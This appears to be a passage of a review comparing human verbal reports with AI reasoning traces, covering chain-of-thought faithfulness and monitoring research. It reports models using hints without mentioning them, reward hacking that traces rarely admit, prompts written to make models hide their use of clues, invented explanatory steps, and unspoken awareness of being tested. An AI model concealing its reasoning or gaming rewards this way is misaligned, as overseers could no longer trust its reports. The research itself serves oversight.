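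Still, the experimenter had shown people a picture and asked them to justify choosing it, which practically invited them to describe what they saw. We can't infer from this how often people invent reasons when nobody has deceived them. But choice blindness shows that a person can invent a reason sincerely and without apparent effort, so sincerity is weak evidence that the reason is true.

### What eye movements can check

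In *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared different records of how 36 Chinese university students filled gaps in English texts from a list of words. They tracked the eyes of 17 students, who described their thinking afterwards. Another nine thought aloud, and the other ten reported their thinking after each choice.

One student filled the gap in "celebrating the _____ festivals" with "traditional." The eye-tracker recorded when she looked at the neighboring words and when she searched the list, but only her later report showed that she had relied on the neighboring words for the answer. Another student, who thought aloud, gave the same answer but said nothing about searching the list. His report did show that he was working out which part of speech he needed. It also showed that he mistook "lamb" for "lame" elsewhere,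 which eye movements could not have shown.

The claim that students' reports left out searching is an inference, because Yang and colleagues did not track the eyes of the students who thought aloud. They judged that eye movements alone could identify 13 of 47 known reading strategies, mostly kinds of skimming and scanning. That comparison favors verbal reports, because earlier researchers had compiled the list from such reports. In an older study that Yang and colleagues describe, Williams and Davids found that soccer players who thought aloud left out some rapid shifts of attention. But the players mentioned things they had noticed out of the corner of their eye, which the eye-tracker could not record.

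Eye-tracking can also affect what it measures. Of the 17 students, 13 said that it had disturbed them, though most said the effect was small or occurred only at the start. One deliberately avoided looking at any word for too long. Eye movements show where people look but not why, so they are better for detecting omissions than fabrications. For instance, they could show that a shopper kept looking back at the rightmost stockings, but not whether the shopper's opinion of the weave was sincere.

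### Accurate but incomplete

In *The Proper Protocol* (1994), Nisbett's former coauthor Timothy Wilson treated accuracy and completeness as separate questions. He argued that people who think aloud may accurately report what passes through their minds while processes they are unaware of also affect the result. This reconciles much of the earlier dispute. The card sorters can be right about their rules because an announced rule is a conscious thought, while the shoppers can be wrong about why they chose their stockings because they need not have been aware of the effect of position.

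Ericsson and Simon held a similar view. According to the Carnegie Foundation's *The Think-Aloud Protocol* (2007), they compared studying a protocol to watching a dolphin, because the observer sees the dolphin only when it surfaces and must infer its path underwater. In their 1998 paper, Ericsson and Simon called think-aloud reports a relatively incomplete record of the knowledge and processes behind a successful performance. They recommended working out in advance all the ways someone could do the task, so that an analyst can tell which ways fit the fragments reported.

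Ericsson and Simon also review a 1974 experiment, by a different Wilson, that provides a way to measure what reports leave out. People learned a concept, wrote down their rule and sorted some test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using only what they had written, and strangers sorted them using the same written rules. People's second sorts agreed more closely with the strangers' sorts than with their own first sorts. They must have used some knowledge the first time that they didn't write down, although all the sorts were fairly similar. In a second experiment, the written rules left out the most when people were partway through learning. They were almost complete at the beginning and once people had mastered the concept.

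### Ranking the types of report

These experiments suggest the following order, in which 1 is the lowest risk and 5 the highest.

| What the person reports | Omission | Fabrication | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current thoughts, spoken during the task | 1 | 1 | Card sorters almost always did what they said they would, but the student filling gaps didn't mention searching the word list |
| How they solved a problem they have just finished | 2 | 2 | People who could see only their answer gave less complete reports than those who spoke during the task, in the experiment by Russo and colleagues; children claimed to have calculated when they had used a shortcut |
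| What they thought some time ago | 4 | 3 | Students misremembered their own opinions on busing |
| Whether a particular influence affected them | 3 | 5 | Asking about the word pairs raised the share of students who mentioned them from almost none to a third; 86% of readers credited a passage that had no detectable effect |
| Why they made a choice | 5 | 4 | No shopper mentioned the position of the stockings; people justified choosing faces that they had rejected |

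The first two ranks have the best support, though Kirk and Ashcraft found that leading instructions can make an immediate report much less reliable. The order of the other three is less certain because the experiments used different tasks and few measured both kinds of error. The last two types lead to similar amounts of fabrication. Asking about a particular influence ranks worse because the question supplies the false answer, whereas someone who has to explain a choice may still happen to name a real reason.

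Delay doesn't always distort people's reports. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a 2023 lecture, describes two experiments in which people judged whether sums such as 7 + 4 = 12 were correct. In one, the researchers asked about people's methods after every problem, and in the other only at the end of the session. The answers were very similar, and most people said they had either counted or remembered the sum. People can probably remember a simple method they used repeatedly, even if they have forgotten the individual problems. We shouldn't expect them to remember a method they used once, for three seconds, in the middle of something else.

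## What model traces leave out or invent

Researchers test reasoning traces much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people in 1977. They put a hint in the prompt that favors one answer, confirm that the hint changes the model's answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. The design works better on models because a researcher can give the same model the same question with and without the hint, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups.

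### Hints in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the prompt began with several worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). Models then became more likely to choose (A) on a new question and wrote reasoning to support it. The researchers checked 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the pattern. Similarly, the shoppers who favored the rightmost stockings had not mentioned position as a reason.

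Turpin and colleagues tested earlier models, which had not been trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer key obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

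Some of those changes would have happened without the hint, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues estimated how many by counting changes to answers that the hint did not favor. Suppose each question has n options. Let p be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer, and q the share on which it switches to one of the other n − 2 options. If random switches are spread evenly, q/(n − 2) of them land on the hinted answer by chance, and the share of switches that the hint really caused is

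α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

The researchers divided the raw acknowledgment rate by α. For example, with four options, p = 40% and q = 10%, chance accounts for 5 of the 40 percentage points, so α = 0.875 and a raw rate of 35% becomes 40%.

Random switches may not be spread evenly across the four options, however, because a model that has ruled out two will guess between the other two. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a check in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 science questions twice without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a hint to the right answer, those 16 changes would have looked like cases where the model used the hint and didn't mention it.

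### Results for more models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave versions of the same six hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. One hint, which only moved the hinted answer to the top of the list, seldom worked and was hard to score. With the other five, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the trials.

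Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. It judged that 69.7% of all traces did, but the share was only 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did not predict well how often it acknowledged hints. The kind of hint mattered more, as the table shows. The last column gives results from a second method, in which a keyword search picked out obvious mentions and a panel of three models judged the remaining traces.

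| Hint | What the prompt contained | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A claim that a Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags listing this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
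| Grader hacking | A statement that the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | A statement that this answer came from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often and hints that applied social pressure least often. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps models deliberate in writing about whether to use a suspicious hint but can agree with a professor without deliberating.

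We shouldn't count on traces to reveal misconduct to a monitor. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1's rate in Young's experiment was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues reported. The difference doesn't show that the model had become more open, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judges used different criteria, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

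### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The choice of judge can change the result greatly. For the professor hint, the two methods in the table differ by more than 43 points on the same traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found 883 traces that only the keywords and panel counted as acknowledging the professor, and only two that Claude Sonnet 4 alone counted. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

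The methods disagree because a trace can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. It might note that a professor favors C, go through the chemistry, and arrive at C. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment, while a stricter judge may decide that the trace presents the chemistry as the reason. Neither method can determine from the text whether the hint or the chemistry led to the answer. The mention is enough for a monitor that only needs to detect an attempt to influence the model, but a researcher studying causes needs evidence beyond the mention.

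It also matters whether the judge reads the traces or only the final answers, which mention the hint much less often. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces in Young's first paper mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this gap as models suppressing what they had recognized. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, which they could do in a short reply without discussing the hint.

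A trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace has to compress a great deal of parallel computation into a few sentences, so it will leave out some things that mattered. In the three small models they tested, traces omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. Sampling more traces helped with the professor hint. For Google's Gemma 3, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%. Sampling more made little difference when the hint was given through metadata tags or black squares marking the answer.

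This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a monitor normally gets one trace. Even if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. A more useful finding comes from Zaman and Srivastava, who estimated how much of a hint's effect came directly from the prompt and how much came through the text the model wrote after reading it. Some of the effect came through the text even when the text never referred to the hint. In those cases, the model's written reasoning helped produce the hinted answer, but the model didn't explain why it reasoned that way.

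These tests also leave most of the models' responses unexamined. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many didn't mention the cue. Earlier work had counted all such traces as faithful. Omitting the cue is harmless if it had no effect, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that it had none.

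### Hints that take reasoning to use

METR thought these experiments had tested the least favorable case. A model can use "the answer is A" within a single forward pass, without needing to write about it. To test hints that take work to use, METR built 131 clues, some as plain as Anthropic's and others hidden in emails, code or test reports. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were math problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess. METR kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a model that got one right with a clue had almost certainly used it.

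METR also measured how hard each clue was by showing the clue on its own to the model and requiring an immediate answer. If the model was right at least 99% of the time, METR called the clue trivial. If it was right no more than 1% of the time, the model needed to write out its reasoning. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic's test were trivial for every model it tried.

METR then used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the trace to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts a trace that shows every major step from the clue to the answer, even if it misdescribes where the steps came from. If the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, for example, a trace that describes a dream about multiplying 8 by 2 and later raises the question of what 16 plus 7 is fails the strict test but passes the relaxed one. A trace that attributes the answer, 23, to divine inspiration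 fails both.

The models were unreliable by the strict definition even with difficult clues, but by the relaxed definition they almost never failed when a clue required written reasoning. In 21,272 traces from such cases, METR found only three that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps, and the models may not have used the clue in those three.

A team of specialists spent 119 hours writing prompts to make the models hide what they were doing. One prompt had the model talk like a caveman and credit its ideas to the trees and the stars. In one resulting trace, the model worked out the last two digits of 56,892 and then said it had counted 92 stars. The model made up the source of the number, but its trace still showed the calculation.

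Ericsson and Simon defended verbal reports similarly, by arguing that people can't report influences they never attended to. A model using a trivial clue likewise has no intermediate step it needs to write down. But Ericsson and Simon had no independent record of what people attended to, whereas METR measured beforehand whether a model could use each clue without writing out its reasoning.

The parallel with human reports is limited, though, because a person can attend to something without mentioning it, while METR's result depends on the model needing its trace to do the reasoning. The result will therefore weaken as models do more in a single forward pass.

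The models in this experiment also had little reason to hide anything. By default, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an emphatic prompt telling the models to use them. METR acknowledges that using a clue under instructions only loosely resembles sabotage, and that training could make models better at concealment than prompting did.

### Preferences that an agent finds for itself

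Hints in these experiments usually arrive in the user's message, but an AI agent can also come across an influence while searching email or looking up notes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's trace is less likely to mention an influence found this way. In one scenario, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can tell whether the user is liberal or conservative. This information comes from either the user's message or a tool result, and it takes the form of either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

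The researchers then checked whether the answer followed the user's preference and whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between the user's message and a tool was 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B but only 8 for GLM 5.2.

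Misunderstanding the material wasn't the cause. The researchers asked 11 of the 15 models which side the material favored, and each was right more than 80% of the time. Across all the models, answers followed the preference 43% to 58% of the time in every condition.

The risk to someone relying on the trace is the share of all cases in which the model adopts the preference silently:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

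If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

Asking models to be more open didn't reliably help. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between the two channels in seven models. In the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mainly because they more often adopted preferences from the user's message without acknowledging them. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by no more than seven points.

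The preferences that took more inference produced less disclosure, which seems to conflict with METR's finding, but the kind of inference may explain the difference. Sensing from a few emails that their owner is conservative is more like recognizing a face than calculating a remainder, and a model may need no written steps for it. Gema and colleagues also required an explicit decision to tailor the answer, which is closer to METR's strict definition than to its relaxed one. Bias, flattery and slanted advice may therefore be harder to detect in a trace than a scheme that needs planning. METR expected traces to be poor evidence of behavior as simple as answering sycophantically.

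### Invented arithmetic

Hint experiments are better at finding omissions than fabrications. When a trace leaves out the professor's hint and argues for C from the facts, the argument might have been made up to justify the answer, or it might have contributed to it. To show that a step in the trace did not occur, researchers need evidence of what the model did instead.

A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey obtained such evidence for a simple sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The team built a more readable approximation of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced which parts of it contributed to each answer. When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes in parallel. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

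When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The tracing showed no sign of a carried 1. The model presumably learned the explanation from people's accounts of addition, but learned a different way to add during training.

This is an explanation after the fact, not a trace. The model had produced 95 without writing any steps, so the text held no record of how it got the answer. Asking it to explain was much like asking an adult how they got 7 from 3 and 4. The explanation also fails Nisbett and Wilson's test for awareness, since anyone who had been to school could have given it without knowing anything about the model. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" while working, later passes could have used the 15 and the 1, and the description would have been at least partly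 true.

Traces can also contain invented steps. In another example from the same work, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to check a calculation that multiplied the cosine of a large number by five, and said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. The researchers' tracing indicated that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4, though the written steps would look like an ordinary derivation to a reader.

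These are individual cases, so they don't show how common such inventions are. The tracing works on an approximation of the model, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model without the long training in reasoning that later models receive.

### What models can report about themselves

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues tested whether a model's statements about itself are always borrowed from human writing, as the invented carrying might suggest. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on example choices between things like apartments, loans and vacations. Each choice followed random weights, such as how much natural light mattered relative to quiet surroundings, so nobody could guess the models' preferences. The examples showed the choices but never stated the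 weights.

The researchers then asked the models how much each feature mattered. The answers correlated with the weights the models had learned. Because those weights were random, common knowledge about apartments would not have helped the models guess them. Training the models to report some weights more accurately also improved their reports on choices outside that training. These results are stronger than those of Nisbett and Bellows, whose readers did no better than outside observers. But the models had learned each preference from many examples, so they may be much worse at reporting a hint they see only once.

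In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested introspection more directly by recording the pattern of internal numbers that goes with a concept, adding it to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation, and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing. In the successful cases, the model reported the injected thought before writing anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

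Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the trick with the swapped photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he also added the matching concept to its earlier processing, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, unlike the answers of the people who justified the wrong photograph.

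A success rate of 20% is too low to rely on such reports, and the setup is artificial. But the result does rule out the view that models have no access to their internal states. We can't tell from a single fluent report whether it comes from that access or from what people usually say.

### Internal activity as an independent check

Siegler and Stern could reject a child's claim to have calculated an answer because the child had answered in three seconds. Response time is of little use for checking a model's claims about its method, since each token passes through the same layers whichever method the model uses. But researchers can inspect a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that its layers compute, in far more detail than they can record a child's brain activity. They can also test a suspected cause by changing an activation and seeing whether the answer changes.

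The logit lens, one of the simpler tools, converts the numbers at a middle layer into the words they are closest to. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to traces that didn't mention the hint and checked whether hint-related words such as "professor" still ranked among the top five at any layer. This can show that information about the hint was present while the model wrote, but not that it affected the answer, so they also estimated causal effects.

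A newer method produces whole descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a passage of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both are rewarded according to how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Such omissions matter for monitoring because a model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

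The training discourages omissions, since leaving something important out of a description should make the activation harder to rebuild. It does less to prevent fabrication, because the second copy could learn to ignore false details. The two copies could also, in principle, develop a private code like the one Levy and colleagues imagined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards readable or faithful descriptions, although the descriptions did become more informative during training. They checked their main findings with other methods.

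By December 2026, this kind of work had become a priority at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which Claude Mythos 5.2 did much better than earlier Claude models.

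Lindsey reported that translating activations into text was proving workable and that Anthropic already ran monitors based on such tools in production, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. A translation is also a model's report, so it can leave things out or invent them. When a translation contradicts a trace, investigators have no evidence as decisive as a child's three-second answer, and they need further experiments to find out which is wrong.

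## Which features of human protocols predict errors

A protocol can leave out most of what influenced someone and still contain a sign that they are about to make a mistake. Psychologists and education researchers have looked for such signs by comparing what people say when they get problems right and when they get them wrong. Most of these comparisons use finished attempts. Far fewer studies have tested whether the signs appear before the error and hold for new people and new problems, as monitoring requires.

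### How speech becomes data

Before researchers can count anything in a recording, they have to divide it into segments and label them. In *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, Zeng and Tao (2026) followed the usual steps to study 12 science teachers and 12 middle school students, who thought aloud while solving science problems with computer simulations. They transcribed about five hours of speech and split the text into segments, starting a new one whenever the person's thinking seemed to change. Two coders independently gave each segment one of 20 labels, such as "planning," "guessing" or "being confused."

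How researchers split a transcript limits what they can find. *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving* (Zepeda and Nokes-Malach, 2023) splits transcripts at clauses and natural pauses, which is convenient for counting different kinds of remark. *Using Think-Aloud Data to Understand Relations between Self-Regulation Cycle Characteristics* (Borchers, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead groups everything a student said between consecutive actions in a computer tutor, which let the researchers check whether a remark came before a right or wrong step.

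A coding scheme defines the labels and how to handle borderline cases. In the scheme Borchers and colleagues used, "I need to do the unit conversion next" counts as planning because it involves a concept, while "I'm going to fill out this blank with the unit gram" counts as enacting because it only announces an action.

Ideally, coders don't know whether the person got the answer right. A coder who knows that an answer is wrong may hear doubt in a pause they would otherwise ignore, and doubt will then seem to predict errors.

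Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 10% of statements as doubtful. If they chose those statements at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of statements. If they actually agree on 91%, then κ = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values above 0.80 are almost perfect. Zeng and Tao's coders reached 0.90, and Borchers and colleagues' coders reached 0.77 to 1.00, depending on the label.

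A high kappa shows that coders apply the labels consistently, but coders with the same training can make the same mistake about what someone was thinking. Labels with a low kappa usually predict errors poorly, because they depend on who assigned them.

Coding transcripts by hand is also slow. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two researchers took an average of more than eight hours each to code 50 short transcripts. At that rate, coding all 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them in less than two hours for $74, although it agreed with the two researchers less than they agreed with each other.

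### Sticking with the first answer

If you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? The answer is second, but many people immediately think "first." Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, gave 201 people ten riddles of this kind. In their first study, on a university campus, 47 people thought aloud and 52 did not. In the second, 102 people thought aloud online.

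Raters noted whether people reconsidered their first answer and whether they gave a reason for or against any answer. In both studies, people who did these things more often gave more correct answers and fewer *lured* answers (the tempting wrong ones). But many individual answers didn't fit this pattern.

| Type of answer | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that showed reflection | 80.2% | 68.5% |
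| Correct answers that showed none | 19.8% | 31.5% |
| Lured answers that showed none | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| Lured answers that showed reflection | 28.5% | 24.2% |

One person who reflected and still got it wrong said, "1st … or is that a trick? … I'd say 1st."

These percentages start from the answer and look back at the speech, whereas a monitor has to work from the speech to the chance of an error. That chance depends on how common errors are. If half of all answers are lured, the first study's figures imply that the chance of an answer being wrong when the speaker showed no reflection is

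(0.5 × 0.715) / (0.5 × 0.715 + 0.5 × 0.198) = 78%

If only one answer in ten is lured, the chance falls to 29%, and most answers a monitor flagged for lack of reflection would be correct.

The percentages also depend on uncertain coding. In the first study, three raters judged each recording before learning the final answers, but their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for reconsidering and 0.43 for giving reasons. The second study repeated the result with new people, but the principal investigator did all the rating, so the raters were not independent.

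Some people may not have needed to reflect because they already knew the answer. In about 27% of the recordings in the first study and 17% in the second, people mentioned having seen at least one of the riddles before. These people gave more correct answers than the others, by 1.13 standard deviations in the first study and 0.90 in the second. A remark such as "I've seen these questions on TikTok" may therefore be a better sign of a correct answer than careful reasoning.

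Byrd and colleagues also asked people after each riddle whether the tempting answer had occurred to them. The more often people said yes, the more tempting answers they accepted, and the relationship was almost perfect. However, anyone who accepted a tempting answer must have thought of it, so part of this relationship holds by definition.

The pattern was much weaker in an earlier think-aloud study of the mathematical version of the test, by Szaszi and colleagues. In the best-known problem from that version, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. In the study, 39% of lured answers involved reflection on the first response, and 77% of correct answers were correct from the start. People often solve such problems without changing their minds and often remain wrong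 after reconsidering. One explanation is that reconsidering helps only if a person can do the mathematics.

### Options never tried and searches that go nowhere

Wurgaft and colleagues had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 people played without thinking aloud. Each person had ten problems and up to three minutes per problem. A language model then turned each transcript into a graph of the operations the person had considered, much like Waterman and Newell's graphs.

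People did much worse on problems that required division. For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 only as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The success rate was 20% on the 29 problems of this kind and 59% on the rest. Of the people who failed a problem that required division, 47% never tried dividing, as far as their transcripts show.

This finding helps explain why people fail, but it would be hard for a monitor to use. Anyone who never divides will fail a problem that calls for division, but applying this rule means knowing in advance which problems require division. Most of the problems didn't, and people seldom tried dividing on any of them, so not dividing is weak evidence of failure when the solution is unknown.

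People also tried more operations on the problems they failed, but they had more time on those problems, because a trial ended when someone solved the problem and otherwise ran for the full three minutes. They may also have been searching without making progress. To learn whether trying more operations predicts failure, researchers would have to compare what people said in a fixed period, such as the first minute.

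In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) found a similar pattern in matchstick problems. They asked 189 people to correct false equations in Roman numerals by moving one stick, for example by turning IV = III + III into VI = III + III. People considered about two fewer possible moves on the first problem they solved than on the problems they had failed before it. Here too, failed attempts always lasted until the time limit, in this case four minutes.

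Working backwards from the goal seemed to help in the Game of 24. A player might notice that 4 × 6 = 24 and then try to make a 4 and a 6. People solved 65% of the problems on which they set one such subgoal and 53% of those on which they set none. They solved 47% of those on which they set more than one, which was not reliably different from the rate with none. Perhaps people set a second subgoal mainly when the first one has failed.

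Wurgaft and colleagues report that the subgoal results were weaker or not significant when either of two other language models coded the transcripts instead of Claude. Those models made many more coding errors, so the results from Claude's coding may be the right ones. But the finding still needs replication, because it depends on which model codes the transcripts and because people set subgoals in only 9% of trials.

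In 1,240 of the experiment's 6,400 think-aloud trials, people said nothing relevant to the task, even though the software reminded them to speak when they were too quiet. The researchers excluded these trials, so we don't know whether people were more likely to fail when they said nothing relevant.

### Planning and monitoring

*Learning to Think Mathematically* (Schoenfeld, 1992) draws on more than a hundred videotapes of students working on unfamiliar mathematics problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and kept to it without reviewing it. These attempts failed when the first approach was wrong.

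Schoenfeld also tried to change this behavior. In his problem-solving course, he regularly asked students what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. By the end of the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the old pattern, and the students solved more problems. This is better evidence than a comparison of good and bad attempts, although the course also taught other techniques. Many of the students worked in pairs, so they were explaining themselves to a partner, not simply thinking aloud.

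For *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud while studying worked examples in physics, and then compared the four who did best on later problems with the four who did worst. The good solvers had explained more of the steps to themselves and had more often noticed that they didn't understand something. The comparison covers only eight students, chosen by their scores, so it describes a difference and doesn't test a prediction. But later experiments on self-explanation suggest that explaining contributed to the good solvers' success.

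Later studies of learning have repeated part of this result. Researchers count *metacognitive* remarks, in which people plan, monitor or evaluate their own thinking. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students’ Think-Aloud Protocols* (Lim, Bannert and colleagues, 2021) recorded 29 university students who spent 45 minutes learning about three topics and writing an essay. It replicated earlier links between metacognitive activities and students' ability to apply what they had learned to new problems. In one earlier study it describes, successful students prepared before they began and evaluated their learning, whereas evaluation was absent among less successful students. These findings are about who learns more over a session, and they don't show when a particular student is about to make a mistake.

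Zepeda and Nokes-Malach found the opposite relationship during problem solving. They gave students 15 minutes to invent a way of deciding which of four pitching machines was the most reliable. The analysis covers 44 students who did not already know the statistics involved. Students who devoted a larger share of their remarks to monitoring scored lower, by 0.37 standard deviations for each standard deviation of monitoring. The evidence is weak because the full statistical model, which also included correcting and evaluating, was not significant. Monitoring also did not predict scores on a later test.

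The different meanings of "monitoring" may explain the conflict. Schoenfeld was interested in whether students reviewed their approach and changed it if necessary. Zepeda and Nokes-Malach counted any remark that showed awareness of one's own understanding, and many of these were negative, such as "I do not understand this." Their students averaged about three monitoring remarks each, but fewer than one remark about correcting an error or trying something else. A student who notices a problem and does nothing about it will probably still get the answer wrong.

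Borchers and colleagues examined what ten students said immediately before each step as they solved chemistry problems with computer tutors. The students made 630 attempts, including requests for hints, which counted as failures. The researchers reported odds ratios. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and an odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds were half as high when students made a given kind of remark. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean for a student who otherwise had a 50% chance of success.

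| What the student said before the attempt | Odds ratio | Chance of success, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Realized that something was wrong | 0.34 | 25% |
| Read or restated information | 0.53 | 35% |
| Stated a conceptual plan | 1.05 | 51% |
| Announced or described an action | 1.55 | 61% |

Planning made no detectable difference. Realizing that something was wrong had the largest effect, but it came before only 37 attempts, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.84. Students often realized their error because the tutor had just marked an answer wrong. The remark may therefore add little to the tutor's own records, which show that a student who has just made one mistake is likely to make another.

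In a fuller version of the model, features of the students' speech accounted for 6.5% of the variation in success, and differences between students accounted for another 14%, more than twice as much.

### Hesitation, hedging and the amount of talk

The evidence is mixed on whether statements like "I'm not sure" predict errors. In an earlier study that Zepeda and Nokes-Malach review, students who more often said things like "I do not understand this" did worse at applying what they had learned, while saying things like "that makes sense" was unrelated to performance. But in the study by Chi and colleagues, good solvers noticed more failures of understanding than poor ones. Zeng and Tao likewise coded 30 segments as confusion among the teachers and four among the students, or about 4% and 1% of everything each group said.

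Expressed confusion may be a bad sign only in some comparisons. Among students of similar ability working on the same problem, the confused ones are probably having more trouble. Across a wider range of ability, people who know more may be better at noticing what they don't understand. Zeng and Tao's groups also differed in age and education, so the teachers may simply have been more used to describing their thinking.

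Individual words have not predicted errors much better. Borchers and colleagues tested 838 words for differences in how often they occurred before right and wrong attempts. "What's" occurred 11 times before wrong attempts and never before right ones, while "good" occurred four times before wrong attempts and 11 times before right ones. With so many words, some will differ this much by chance, and no difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for this. The ten most distinctive words on each side did not include "maybe," "think" or any other obvious hedge. A study of ten students could easily miss a modest effect, but the result does not support monitors that search for particular words.

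Long silences may be an unreliable sign of difficulty. Nasvytis and Fan found that the share of time people spent talking was 6.7 percentage points higher on problems they solved than on problems they failed. Part of the difference came from people who received the same kind of problem repeatedly. They talked more after their first success, when they could reuse the solution, so the extra talk may have resulted from knowing what to do. Silence can also come just before success, as it did in the 1937 study of insight problems.

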